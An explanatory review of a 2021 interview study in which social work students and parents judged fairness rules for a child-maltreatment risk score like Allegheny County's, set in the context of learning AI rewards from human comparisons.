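# Eliciting fairness criteria from affected people for AI value learning: the child-welfare interviews

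## Value learning, call screening and the fairness rules in question

Value learning is the attempt to get an AI system to infer its goals from what people say, choose or do, instead of having its designers write them. Researchers use it when a goal is hard to write down. Fairness is one such goal, because few people can state a rule that would sort all decisions correctly, even though most can point to a decision they find unfair.

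Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed twelve social workers and parents about a risk score of the kind that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses when it screens calls about possible child maltreatment. They wanted to learn these people's normative criteria, the standards by which they judged a prediction fair or unfair. Whether a learning system could take its aims from such answers depends on how these systems take in human judgments, what the county does with a call, and what the fairness rules that the researchers presented to participants require.

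### From comparisons to a reward

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe value learning in three steps taken from earlier work: identifying which values matter in a setting, estimating how much weight each person gives them, and combining different people's weights. They know of no method that covers the whole task.

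Most value-learning methods express what they learn as a reward, a number assigned to an output or action, which the system is trained to maximise. One way to find a reward is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers it from people's behaviour by assuming that they maximise it as well as they can. The main difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The other common way is to ask people which of two options is better and use their answers to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward people would assign to an output. Comparisons are popular because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give calibrated scores. Interviews about fairness belong with this second approach because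 they collect people's answers rather than observe their behaviour.

The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward, and σ, the logistic function, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose people say which of two hotline reports, A or B, the county should look into first. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would be expected to put A first. With a difference of 2, the figure would be about 88, and with no difference it would be 50.

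Training reverses this calculation, starting from people's answers and adjusting the unknown rewards r to make those answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. With the rewards above, a person who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31, while a person who picks B adds 1.31 and pulls the two rewards closer together. If 73 out of 100 people pick A, the fitted rewards differ by almost exactly 1.

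Answers to pairwise comparisons determine only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 fit the answers just as well as 2 and 1, so Pukdee and colleagues describe the score as fixed only up to a constant shift. In call screening, a reward learned from such comparisons can rank report A above report B, but it has no natural zero, so someone has to supply a separate cutoff for deciding whether B deserves an investigation at all.

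Developers can use this model without believing that human values are numbers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model deliberately minimal and recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts unseen comparisons, not by treating its raw score as an absolute measure. In practice, though, the minimal model has become the usual way to treat values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither defined nor described what a value was. The sample leans toward preference-based work because the reviewers started from four well-known papers on training with human feedback and similar methods and then followed the citations, but it still fairly represents the work a newcomer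 to the field would meet first.

### What a reward needs from people

To fit a reward function to what people say, a developer needs judgments about a definite object, answers that are comparable across cases and stable over time, and a way to combine different people's answers.

Value learning needs judgments about something specific because of the form of its data. Each entry in a comparison dataset records a situation, the option the person preferred and the option they turned down. Someone who says that the county should have sent an investigator to this family before that one has supplied all three, while someone who says only that the county ought to respect families has expressed a value but supplied none of them.

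Ranking reports by a learned reward requires consistent preferences and training comparisons that connect different kinds of cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and that a single number determines them. Suppose a person puts report A before B because the child in A is younger, B before C because the family in B has a longer history of referrals, and C before A because the allegation in C is graver. Each answer is reasonable, but no three numbers can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), so a reward model has to misrepresent at least one of these answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise explains that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), learned rewards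 allow meaningful comparison only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If people compare infants' cases only with other infants' cases, and adolescents' only with other adolescents', the learned rewards don't show how an infant's case ranks against an adolescent's.

Answers also have to remain valid over time, because a reward model doesn't change until someone retrains it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this a central objection to learning from human feedback, since between retrainings the system has no ongoing connection to the values behind its reward. People's values change in the meantime, and the literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes them as competing, dynamic and highly sensitive to context. Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the papers they reviewed as treating values as static, but that figure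 is uncertain because their annotators agreed on this question only about half the time.

The data do not determine how to combine different people's answers. Suppose ten people firmly put report A first and ten others just as firmly put B first. The pooled share is 50%, and the fitted difference is zero. Twenty undecided people tossing coins would produce much the same result, so these figures cannot distinguish deep disagreement from shared indifference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a formal result that where people differ and the data hold only pairwise answers, no finite amount of data reveals the mix of views behind them, and researchers would need rankings of three or more options. Developers commonly combine answers by majority vote or averaging, which *The Specification Trap* criticises for suppressing minority values. Developers must also decide whom to ask in the first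 place, and 91% of the papers in the review by Smart and colleagues did not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow.

### How Allegheny County screens a call

A case begins when someone, such as a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour, reports a worry about a child to a state or county hotline. State staff sort the report into one of two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as state law defines it, including physical and sexual abuse. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect, including truancy and drug use by parents. The county must investigate every CPS referral. It can decide whether to investigate GPS referrals, which have made up about 82% of the total since the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) adopted its risk score, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny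 Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

Call screeners use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) when they exercise this discretion. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. A screener reads the allegations and looks up the family's history in a county database that covers earlier referrals, foster care, courts and jail. The screener then runs the AFST, which scores every child living in the home from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest) but shows only the highest score. The screener recommends that the county either investigate the referral ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). A supervisor reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision.

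The screener sees a label instead of a number at the two ends of the scale. Under the rules in a research summary by Allegheny County DHS (2024), a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 in the household triggers a "high-risk protocol", and the software defaults to screen-in. A score of 1 to 12 with all children aged seven or older triggers a "low-risk protocol", and the default is screen-out. Otherwise, the screener sees the number and there is no default. The county has changed these cutoffs over the years.

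The score is therefore advisory. A person can always decide against it, and the county reports that supervisors regularly do. The default still matters, however, because screening out a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval, while screening in a low-risk one does not. The score is not used after the screening decision. A different caseworker, who never sees it, visits the home and must finish the investigation within 60 days. The investigation may end with no further action, with services or monitoring, or, often as a last resort, with a court order that removes the child.

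Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's public page on the system, refers to the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model's actual target is narrower: the chance that a court will order the child's removal from the home within two years if the county screens the referral in. Removal is an institution's decision, and it stands in for harm, which nobody records directly. The first version of the model also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but DHS dropped that outcome because a high score could then reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

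The tool has been in use since August 2016 and was still in use in 2026. The county's page describes it in the present tense, as a support for professional judgment and not a replacement for it. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in an article published in July 2026, name its third version as the latest.

Fairness comes up so persistently because of race. About 13.5% of the county's population is Black, while more than half of referrals involve a Black child. Before the AFST, the county screened in referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool's introduction narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. Two of the three authors belonged to the team that built the tool, which is a reason to read the estimate alongside other evaluations. By their estimate, most of the gap remained, and the numbers alone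 do not determine how large a gap would be fair.

### Four rules of fairness

Computer scientists have proposed dozens of formal definitions of fairness. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about three that concern groups, and about the treatment of individual cases. The three group definitions refer to a sensitive attribute, a feature whose use in a decision raises a fairness question. The study used five: the alleged victim's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

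The study reduced the 1–20 score to two labels, so let Ŷ = 1 mean the model labels a case high-risk and Ŷ = 0 mean it labels the case low-risk. Let Y be the case's true risk, coded the same way, G the sensitive attribute, with a and b as two groups, and X everything else in the file. A false positive is a child truly at low risk whom the model labels high-risk, which can bring investigators to a family that did not need them. A false negative is a child truly at high risk whom the model labels low-risk, and the county may never look into that case.

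Unawareness requires that the model not use the sensitive attribute, so Ŷ = f(X), with G absent from the inputs. The AFST follows this rule for race, which is not among its predictors, but the screening procedure does not follow it for age, since both protocols depend on the children's ages. The known weakness of unawareness is that other data can stand in for the missing attribute, as a postcode often does for race.

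Statistical parity is the rule that the model must label groups high-risk at equal rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

In Cheng and colleagues' example, a model that labels 75% of infants and 50% of adolescents high-risk breaks the rule, and one that labels 50% of each group high-risk satisfies it. The formula does not include the truth, Y, so a model could pick out the right children in one group, choose at random in the other, and still pass if the percentages matched.

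Equalized odds brings the truth in. It is the rule that false positive and false negative rates must be equal across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The formula compares false positive rates when y = 0 and the shares of truly high-risk children whom the model identifies when y = 1. Equal shares mean equal false negative rates. In the researchers' example of a violation, the false positive rate is 50% for infants and 33% for adolescents, and the false negative rate is 20% for infants and 67% for adolescents. In their example of compliance, the false positive rate is 50% and the false negative rate is 67% in both groups. That model satisfies the rule even though it misses two thirds of high-risk children, because it misses the same share in each group. The weakness most stressed in the literature is that equalized odds can be impossible to achieve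 together with other common rules, such as statistical parity.

Individual fairness drops groups altogether and requires that similar cases receive similar treatment. One standard way to write it is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where x and x′ are two cases, f is the probability with which the model labels a case high-risk, d is the distance between the cases, and L is a constant that sets how fast treatment may change as cases grow less alike. If two families are nearly identical in the respects that matter, d is close to zero and their predictions must nearly coincide. The trouble is that somebody has to supply d, and nobody has an agreed measure of how alike two families are for the purpose of a child-welfare investigation.

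## How the interface and the interview work

Cheng and colleagues' method combines an interactive interface for inspecting a risk model with an interview that a researcher conducts while the participant uses the interface. Critics had objected that earlier ways of collecting people's fairness judgments did not capture the reasons behind them. The interview is meant to draw out those reasons, and the interface gives participants something concrete to judge.

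Repeating the study requires a set of case files, a model that labels each case high-risk or low-risk, and a record of each case's true risk, which is used to calculate the error rates for groups.

### Three views of one model

The case-by-case view shows two cases side by side as cards. Each card shows the model's prediction at the top and the features it is based on below. Hovering over a feature shows its description and possible values. The participant can replace either card with a randomly drawn case, keeping one family fixed while changing the other. Child-welfare screening uses more than 100 attributes, but the researchers showed only some of them because they expected participants to struggle to take in so many.

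In the group view, the participant picks a performance measure (such as the false positive rate) from a list, and then picks attributes from drop-down menus to divide the cases into subgroups. A bar chart shows the measure for each subgroup, with a written description underneath. Someone worried about Black teenage girls, for example, could look at their error rates separately instead of relying on the averages for race, age and gender.

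The similarity view compares one reference case with every other case in the dataset. The reference case is at the far left of a plot, and the other cases are dots, placed further right the less they resemble it. The colour of a dot shows the model's prediction. Participants can set a weight for each feature in a control panel, which changes the positions of the dots. They can also select a dot to compare that case with the reference or make it the new reference.

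### Measuring how alike two cases are

This third view gives participants a way to supply the distance d that individual fairness requires. The software calculates a weighted Euclidean distance between two cases p and q:

d(p, q) = √( Σᵢ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² ).

For each feature i, it takes the difference between the two cases, squares it and multiplies it by the participant's weight wᵢ. It then adds up the results and takes the square root. A weight of zero removes a feature from the comparison.

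Suppose the reference case involves a four-year-old with one earlier referral, case A a six-year-old with five, and case B a 14-year-old with one. Dividing ages by 20 and referrals by 10 puts the two features on similar scales. Case A then differs from the reference by 0.1 in age and 0.4 in referrals, while case B differs by 0.5 in age and not at all in referrals.

| Weights | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest case |
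|---|---|---|---|
| Age 3, referrals 1 | √(3 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.44 | √(3 × 0.5² + 1 × 0²) ≈ 0.87 | A |
| Age 1, referrals 3 | √(1 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.4²) = 0.70 | √(1 × 0.5² + 3 × 0²) = 0.50 | B |

If the model labels the reference case and B high-risk but A low-risk, a participant with the first set of weights sees two similar families with different labels. A participant with the second set sees that the nearest case, B, has the same label as the reference case, and may find nothing wrong.

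The scales matter as much as the weights. Without the divisions by 20 and 10, A would be the nearest case under both sets of weights, because a gap of ten years is a much larger number than a gap of four referrals. Some features, such as the type of allegation, have no natural numerical values, so whoever builds the interface has to decide how far apart neglect and physical abuse are before any participant adjusts a slider.

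The interview also asks people to rank the features by importance, but a ranking gives less information than a set of weights. Someone who ranks referrals above age might weight them 1.2 to 1, which would still leave A nearest, or 3 to 1, which would make B nearest.

Weights of this kind cannot express every view of similarity, because each feature adds its own amount to the total regardless of the other features' values. A participant might think the ages of the child and the alleged perpetrator matter a great deal when the two are unrelated and less when they are related, but a single weight for each age cannot capture that. The distance also measures only how different two cases are. A large weight on age makes a toddler's case and a teenager's case very different without indicating which the county should look into first, so the interview has to collect that judgment separately.

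### The four steps of the interview

The first step uses the case-by-case view with the model's predictions hidden. The participant works through 14 fixed pairs of cases. In each of the first five pairs, the two cases differ in only one feature, a different sensitive attribute each time. In the other nine, they differ in two or three features, such as the family's race and its history of referrals, or the number of parents and the child's age and gender.

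For each pair, the participant chooses one of five answers:

- both cases should get the same label;
- only case A should be labelled high-risk;
- only case B should be labelled high-risk;
- not comfortable answering;
- no opinion.

These options concern labels, not degrees of risk. If a participant thinks both families need a visit but A needs one more urgently, no option fits exactly. The first answer omits the difference in urgency, and the second labels B low-risk. The first answer also leaves open whether both cases should be labeled high-risk or both low-risk.

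The researchers hid the model's predictions because they wanted to know which factors people would consider and what they thought was fair, regardless of the model's output. Seeing a "high-risk" label on a card would encourage participants to agree or disagree with the model. Without the label, they have to decide from the features alone, and the researchers can later compare their judgments with the model's.

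During the same step, the researcher asks one question about each of the three group rules: whether a fair algorithm should be aware of the child's age, whether it should label equal proportions of infants and adolescents high-risk, and whether it should be equally accurate for both. The researcher repeats these questions for the other four sensitive attributes, for 15 in all. Pictures of children sorted into high-risk and low-risk boxes help explain statistical parity and equalized odds. Anyone coding the answers has to remember that a "yes" to the first question is a vote against the rule of unawareness.

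Cheng and colleagues moved the rule questions into the first step to save time, so participants answered them before seeing how often this model was wrong for any group. Their answers are therefore about the rules as shown in the pictures.

In the second step, the software shows the predictions and draws the cases at random. The participant looks for cases or pairs that the model treats unfairly, explains what is wrong, and considers whether the predictions are biased in general. Random pairs can differ in many features at once, which makes them harder to compare. Since participants see different pairs, the researchers cannot tabulate the answers person by person as they can for the fixed 14.

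After ranking the features, the participant moves to the similarity view for the third step. They pick out cases that the algorithm should prioritise and look for similar cases with different predictions. Such a pair may breach individual fairness, judged by the participant's idea of similarity rather than a programmer's.

The group view comes last. The participant defines the groups that concern them most and looks at the model's performance for each. If they believe the model treats one of these groups unfairly, the researcher asks why.

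Participants think aloud throughout, describing what they are looking at and how they are deciding. The technique comes from usability testing, where it helps engineers find out why people misread or get stuck on a piece of software. It is useful here because participants can give the same answer for different reasons. One may want two families treated equally because race should make no difference, and another because neither file contains enough information to separate them. The researchers could tell these reasons apart only from the recording. They also welcomed remarks that were not about fairness itself, including discomfort with using an algorithm in certain cases.

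Cheng and colleagues expected thinking aloud to reveal what participants really thought about the algorithm, but people can only report reasons that they are aware of and willing to share with a researcher.

### What the interview produces as data

| Step | What the participant judges | What the researcher obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 fixed pairs, predictions hidden | For each pair, an ordering, a tie or no judgment |
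| 1 | Three group rules for five attributes | A yes or no to each rule for each attribute |
| 2 | Random pairs, predictions visible | Cases or pairs that the participant considers unfair |
| 3 | All cases against a reference case | A ranking of features or a set of weights, and similar cases with different labels |
| 4 | Groups that the participant defines | Groups that the participant thinks the model treats unfairly |
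| All | Anything on the screen | Spoken reasons |

Twelve interviews can yield at most 168 judgments of fixed pairs and 180 answers about rules. The pair orderings resemble the comparisons developers use to train reward models. But a participant who says yes to equalized odds is making a statement about whole groups of cases, and spoken reasons have no fixed form.

### The participants and the analysis

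The researchers interviewed participants by video call, and participants shared their screens so that they and the interviewer could see the same cases. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, according to the paper, although the 20.5 hours of recorded audio average slightly more than 100 minutes per person. Participants received a $30 gift card.

Because the county's records are sensitive, the researchers showed participants synthetic cases based on them instead of real families' files. Participants also judged a simpler tool than the one the county uses, with two labels in place of a 20-point score, and their answers had no consequences for any child.

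The paper describes the twelve participants as eight social workers and four parents. The eight it calls social workers were all students in social work programmes, and three of them reported no experience as a social worker. The researchers reached the students through the social work departments of four public universities in the United States. Seven of the students were women and one was non-binary, and all were aged 18 to 34. Five were white, one was Black, one was Latinx and one gave their race as "other".

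The researchers found the four parents through their own social media accounts and through parent groups. Three were women aged 45 to 54 and one was a man aged 25 to 34. Two were Asian, one was white and one gave their race as "other". Two had only adult children. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with Allegheny County's child-welfare system, so the parents in the study could in principle be reported to a hotline, but none is known to have been reported there.

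Two of the researchers transcribed the interviews, and the team analysed them with grounded theory, a method for building explanations from qualitative material. Researchers label passages of a transcript by what is happening in them, group the labels into themes, and revise both as they read more. Cheng and colleagues used the sociologist Kathy Charmaz's version, which lets analysts bring in existing ideas. This suited the study because the researchers already had three formal rules in mind. The method is good at showing what kinds of reasons people give, but with twelve participants it cannot show how common each reason is among social workers or parents in general.

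### What newer interfaces changed

More recent interfaces for people without technical training still show participants cases and explain the rules, but they let participants decide more. Several use credit rating because most people know it and can discuss it without specialist knowledge. These therefore provide evidence about the format but not about its use in child welfare.

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) also measured how much unfairness people will tolerate. It gave 18 participants eight fairness metrics, explained down to the level of individual loan applicants, and a slider to set the largest gap they would accept. On average, participants accepted a difference of about 9% between groups. The child-welfare interviews asked only whether a rule should hold, so a person who wanted strict equality and a person who would accept a gap of that size could both have answered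 yes. The credit-rating participants also met in teams afterwards to negotiate a single metric, a stage the child-welfare interviews lacked.

In the 2021 interviews, the researchers fixed five sensitive attributes in advance for the rule questions, and participants could name other groups only in the last step. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) instead had participants select and rank features from a list of 20, match each one with a metric or invent a metric for it, and set a threshold for each match. Between them, participants chose 19 of the 20 features. Fifteen people selected the feature recording an applicant's telephone, which no discrimination law protects, and some considered it irrelevant to whether a person can repay a loan.

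That study was limited too, because it excluded from its analysis the four of its 30 participants who judged fairness by the information the model should use rather than by its results. The unawareness question in the child-welfare interviews at least let participants say which information a model should leave out.

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) allowed for such views in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. Their 18 participants first explained fairness in their own words and then built criteria that software could calculate. They could use a standard metric, combine several, write a new formula or set rules about the model's inputs. Of the 47 criteria, 15 applied a standard metric unchanged and 18 were rules about inputs. One participant required that, among applicants whose credit really was good, unskilled workers should be as likely as everyone else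 to get a good rating.

A developer can check a model against a criterion like that directly, without first having to interpret a transcript. But the criterion already reflects some interpretation. Participants saw explanations of eight standard metrics before they built anything, and the researchers helped turn loose ideas into formulas, which participants then reviewed.

It is also unclear how well people understand the rules they are judging. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tools, including the child-welfare interface, took this understanding for granted. They tested the understanding of 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers with FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies and lets users weight four fairness metrics with sliders. Forty-two of the 70 correctly named the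 most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. But the median score on a test of understanding was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and people with higher scores were no more likely to find the right group.

These scores do not carry over directly to the 2021 interviews. Most of the marks concerned the dashboard's combined fairness score, and only 16% were for questions that asked explicitly what the metrics meant. FairAware's users also worked alone online, whereas a researcher attended every child-welfare interview and could hear misunderstandings. But anyone who later used a yes or no answer without the recording would no longer have that safeguard. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks, such as asking whether a score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. A researcher repeating the child-welfare interviews could put a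 similar check before the 15 rule questions.

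## What the twelve participants said

Each of the twelve participants answered three rule questions about each of five sensitive attributes, so there were 60 answers per rule. Cheng and colleagues report percentages of these answers, not of participants.

| Rule | Support | Answers in favour | Variation by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 66.7% | 40 of 60 | None: eight of twelve people for every attribute |
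| Statistical parity | 43.3% | 26 of 60 | An even split for race |
| Unawareness | 41.7% | 25 of 60 | Two of twelve people for the child's age, six for each other attribute |

Each participant gave the same answer on equalized odds for every attribute, so the 40 answers in favour came from eight people and the 20 against from four. For unawareness, the counts by attribute add up to 26, one more than the reported percentage implies, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.

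Cheng and colleagues saw no difference between the answers of social workers and parents, but with only eight social workers and four parents, this is weak evidence that the two groups agree. If six of the social workers and one of the parents had supported a rule, the gap would have been 50 percentage points (75% against 25%). A gap at least that large would still arise 22% of the time if the seven supporters were scattered at random among the twelve people, so it would be only weak evidence of a real divide.

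### Reasons for and against each rule

Most participants wanted the model to use a child's age because they thought age indicated risk. S2 pointed out that a child too young to speak is in more danger than one who can speak. (The researchers numbered the social work students S1 to S8 and the parents P1 to P4.) S7 also cared about which attributes predict harm, but thought the model should use the type of alleged abuse rather than age. They disagreed partly about how much age improves a prediction once the allegation is known, which is a factual question that research could help settle.

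Participants' main worry about race and gender was discrimination. P3 thought that a model aware of race would leave room for systemic racism, and S4 feared that a model aware of gender would inherit people's biases. Other participants thought that a model unaware of these attributes could also entrench discrimination. P3 also wanted race on record so that someone could report disparities. A developer can keep such records without giving race to the model. The interviewers asked only whether the algorithm should be "aware" of race, which did not distinguish using race for prediction from using it for auditing.

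The question also did not specify whom the model would favour if it did use race. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one on hiring and one on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that ignored group membership, one that favoured historically marginalised groups, one that favoured privileged groups, or one whose treatment of groups was not described. People of all political leanings and identities approved of the algorithm that ignored group membership and condemned the one that favoured privileged groups.

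Participants disagreed about the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral one, while conservatives rated it as low as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, the same split appeared between racial minorities and the dominant racial group. Lima and colleagues attribute the split to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that the field was systematically unjust did not change their opinions. In the child-welfare interviews, someone who wanted the model to use a family's race might have wanted it to correct for past bias or just to predict better, and a one-word answer would not show which.

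Participants tended to see statistical parity as a good goal but not a requirement of fairness. Many objected that groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that is truly at high risk. P4 expected more high-risk cases among younger children, and P1 expected a difference between girls and boys. S7 expected more of the high-risk cases of alleged sexual abuse to involve girls, so they supported parity between girls and boys "with an asterisk", a qualification that a count of yes and no answers would leave out.

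S3 proposed a different rule, under which the model's high-risk labels would match demographic data on who suffers abuse. In the notation used for the other rules, this would be

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Y = 1 | G = g) for every group g.

If 30% of infants and 15% of adolescents were truly at high risk, the model would label them high-risk at those rates, but statistical parity would require the same rate for both groups.

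However, the data record reports and official decisions, not abuse itself. S8 pointed out that children under five are not yet at school and fewer adults see them, so older children may be referred more often without suffering more abuse. S8 used this to argue against statistical parity, but it also counts against S3's alternative, since a model matched to referral data would underestimate the risk to the youngest. S3 accepted that the data under-represent some populations and over-represent others. Cheng and colleagues warn that matching predictions to such data could reinforce historical injustice, a particular concern given how many Black children are already in the system.

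Two participants objected to enforcing parity, whatever the base rates were. S8 worried that the algorithm would focus on "meeting a number", and P2 thought balancing the rates to make the algorithm look fair amounted to manipulation. These objections would not apply to a model whose rates happened to be equal without any adjustment.

Equalized odds came closest to what participants already believed. S4 and S6 both wanted accuracy to be high and the same for every group. The rule guarantees only equal accuracy, and a developer can satisfy it by making the model less accurate for the group it serves better. Participants generally rejected this way of reaching equality, though P3 was willing to accept it. S8 opposed equalized odds because it might mean lowering one group's accuracy. S5 was also unwilling to lower anyone's accuracy but supported the rule for all five attributes.

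Some participants preferred unequal accuracy if it protected more children. If the model could not be equally accurate for everyone, S6 wanted it to do best for larger groups and for those suffering the most abuse. S4 thought it should be more accurate for people of colour, whom S4 considered more at risk. S8 feared that equalizing error rates would hide where the model performed worse. S8 wanted to know this so that people could find out why and improve the model. P1 was less troubled by unequal accuracy because call screeners don't have to follow the score and can allow for its weaknesses.

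S5 added that whether a difference in error rates was unfair depended on "why the difference is there". Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested this idea with 85 people, most of whom had some technical background. Their survey described a cancer-prediction system for two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three joint models:

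- one that was 88% accurate for both groups;
- one that was 83% accurate for both;
- one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when participants did not know their accuracy. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that preserved the gap. They rated it clearly above the one that averaged the two figures and, less decisively, above the one that gave both groups the higher figure. The latter result is surprising because raising accuracy for one group would not have lowered it for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants took the original figures as a reference point.

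The apparent cause of the gap mattered too. If the group with better results also had three or 20 times more training data, participants had no clear favorite among the joint models. If that group had less data, participants were more inclined to accept the gap, presumably because a shortage of data could not explain the other group's worse results. The survey concerned overall accuracy in an imaginary hospital, so it can't establish what people want from call screening. But it suggests that S5's condition was not unusual, and that people may answer a question about equal accuracy differently once they know the cause of a gap.

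### Judgments on the 14 pairs

All twelve participants agreed on only one of the 14 fixed pairs, and ten or more gave the same answer on five. The table shows these five pairs and the three with no majority.

| Pair | What differed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Child's gender | At least ten for equal priority |
| 3 | Family's race | At least ten for equal priority |
| 5 | Alleged perpetrator's gender | At least ten for equal priority |
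| 6 | Allegation, alleged perpetrator's age | All twelve for the more serious allegation |
| 7 | Family's race, referral history | Eleven for the case with more earlier referrals |
| 1 | Child's age | Six for the younger child, five for equal priority |
| 11 | Number of parents, wealth of the region, alleged perpetrator's relationship to the child | Six for the single-parent family in the poorer region with an alleged perpetrator who was not a parent, five for equal priority |
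| 14 | Number of parents, child's age and gender | Five for the younger boy with two parents, three for the older girl with one, four for equal priority |

Between seven and nine people agreed on each of the other six pairs. Cheng and colleagues chose ten as an example threshold for near-consensus and acknowledge that a threshold of nine would raise the number of near-consensus pairs from five to eight. With either threshold, the answers do not point to one fair response for every pair.

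Participants agreed most strongly on two points. Nearly everyone thought gender or race alone should not change a family's label, and nearly everyone thought a more serious allegation or a longer history of referrals should. In pair 6, S4 immediately based the decision on the allegation and saw no need to consider the ages.

Participants disagreed about age. S6 thought a twelve-year-old could explain what was happening more easily than a four-year-old, while S5 did not think age alone should make a difference. Cheng and colleagues report that all participants considered the child's age, the type of allegation and earlier referrals more important than other features. Yet five of the twelve gave equal priority to two children who differed only in age. A participant can hold both views by treating age as something that makes another danger worse, rather than as a danger in itself.

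The researchers noticed two ways of comparing cases. In one, some participants built a story about each family from the facts on its card and asked which child was in more immediate danger. When the card left out details, they imagined what those might be. S1, for example, wondered whether an allegation meant a babysitter not paying attention or something physical or sexual, which would be far more worrying. People who see the same two cards but fill in such gaps differently are in effect judging different cases.

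Other participants looked at the features that differed between the two cases and decided which case each difference was a reason to prioritise. S6 chose between two families this way, picking the one that already had a referral. Participants tended to rely on the features they ranked as most important. If the differences seemed equally important, some counted them. In one comparison, S4 thought there was one reason to prioritise case B (race) and two to prioritise case A (public assistance and socioeconomic status), and so chose A.

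Counting gives each feature the same weight in every case, but in a story the importance of one fact can depend on another. S6 reasoned this way about a child whose only parent was accused of substance abuse. Having one parent mattered because the allegation suggested that this parent could not look after the child, and there was no other parent to step in. The interface's weighted distance cannot represent this dependence between facts.

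### What a yes or no meant

Participants did not all understand the questions about statistical parity and equalized odds the same way. Cheng and colleagues identified three readings in the explanations participants gave for their answers.

| How a participant read the question | What a yes means | What a no means |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule sufficient for fairness? | A model that meets the rule is fair | A model can meet the rule and still be unfair |
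| Is the rule necessary for fairness? | A model that breaks the rule is unfair | A model can break the rule and still be fair |
| Should developers be made to enforce the rule? | They should make the model meet it | They should not, though a model that meets it anyway may be fair |

Suppose all twelve participants believed that equal rates make a model fair, that unequal rates can also be fair, and that nobody should force a model to have equal rates. Those who thought the question was about whether equal rates are enough to make a model fair would say yes, and the rest would say no. Support for the rule would be 33% if four people read the question the first way and 67% if eight did, even though all twelve believed the same things.

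P1 answered no to statistical parity for every attribute, but found the question "weird" because a no seemed to mean that a fair algorithm should not have equal rates. P1 thought similar rates would be ideal but not essential.

The classification is uncertain in places. One participant wanted the rates to be similar but thought it was fine if they were not quite the same. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that parity is sufficient for fairness. The remark shows that the participant did not think parity was necessary, but the participant may only have meant that it was a goal worth aiming for. The researchers also attribute almost the same words to S5 in one part of the paper and to S3 in another.

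How people read the questions could have changed the headline result considerably. P1 and S8 gave ten of the 20 answers against equalized odds, and both objected to enforcing the rule. S8 had the same worry about targets as with statistical parity, and P1 saw no sense in making a model less accurate to make the groups match. If the researchers had asked about a model whose error rates were already equal, these two might have said yes, which would have raised support from 67% to 83%. S5's five answers in favour might have been against it if the question had specified that one group's accuracy would fall, which would have lowered support from 67% to 58%.

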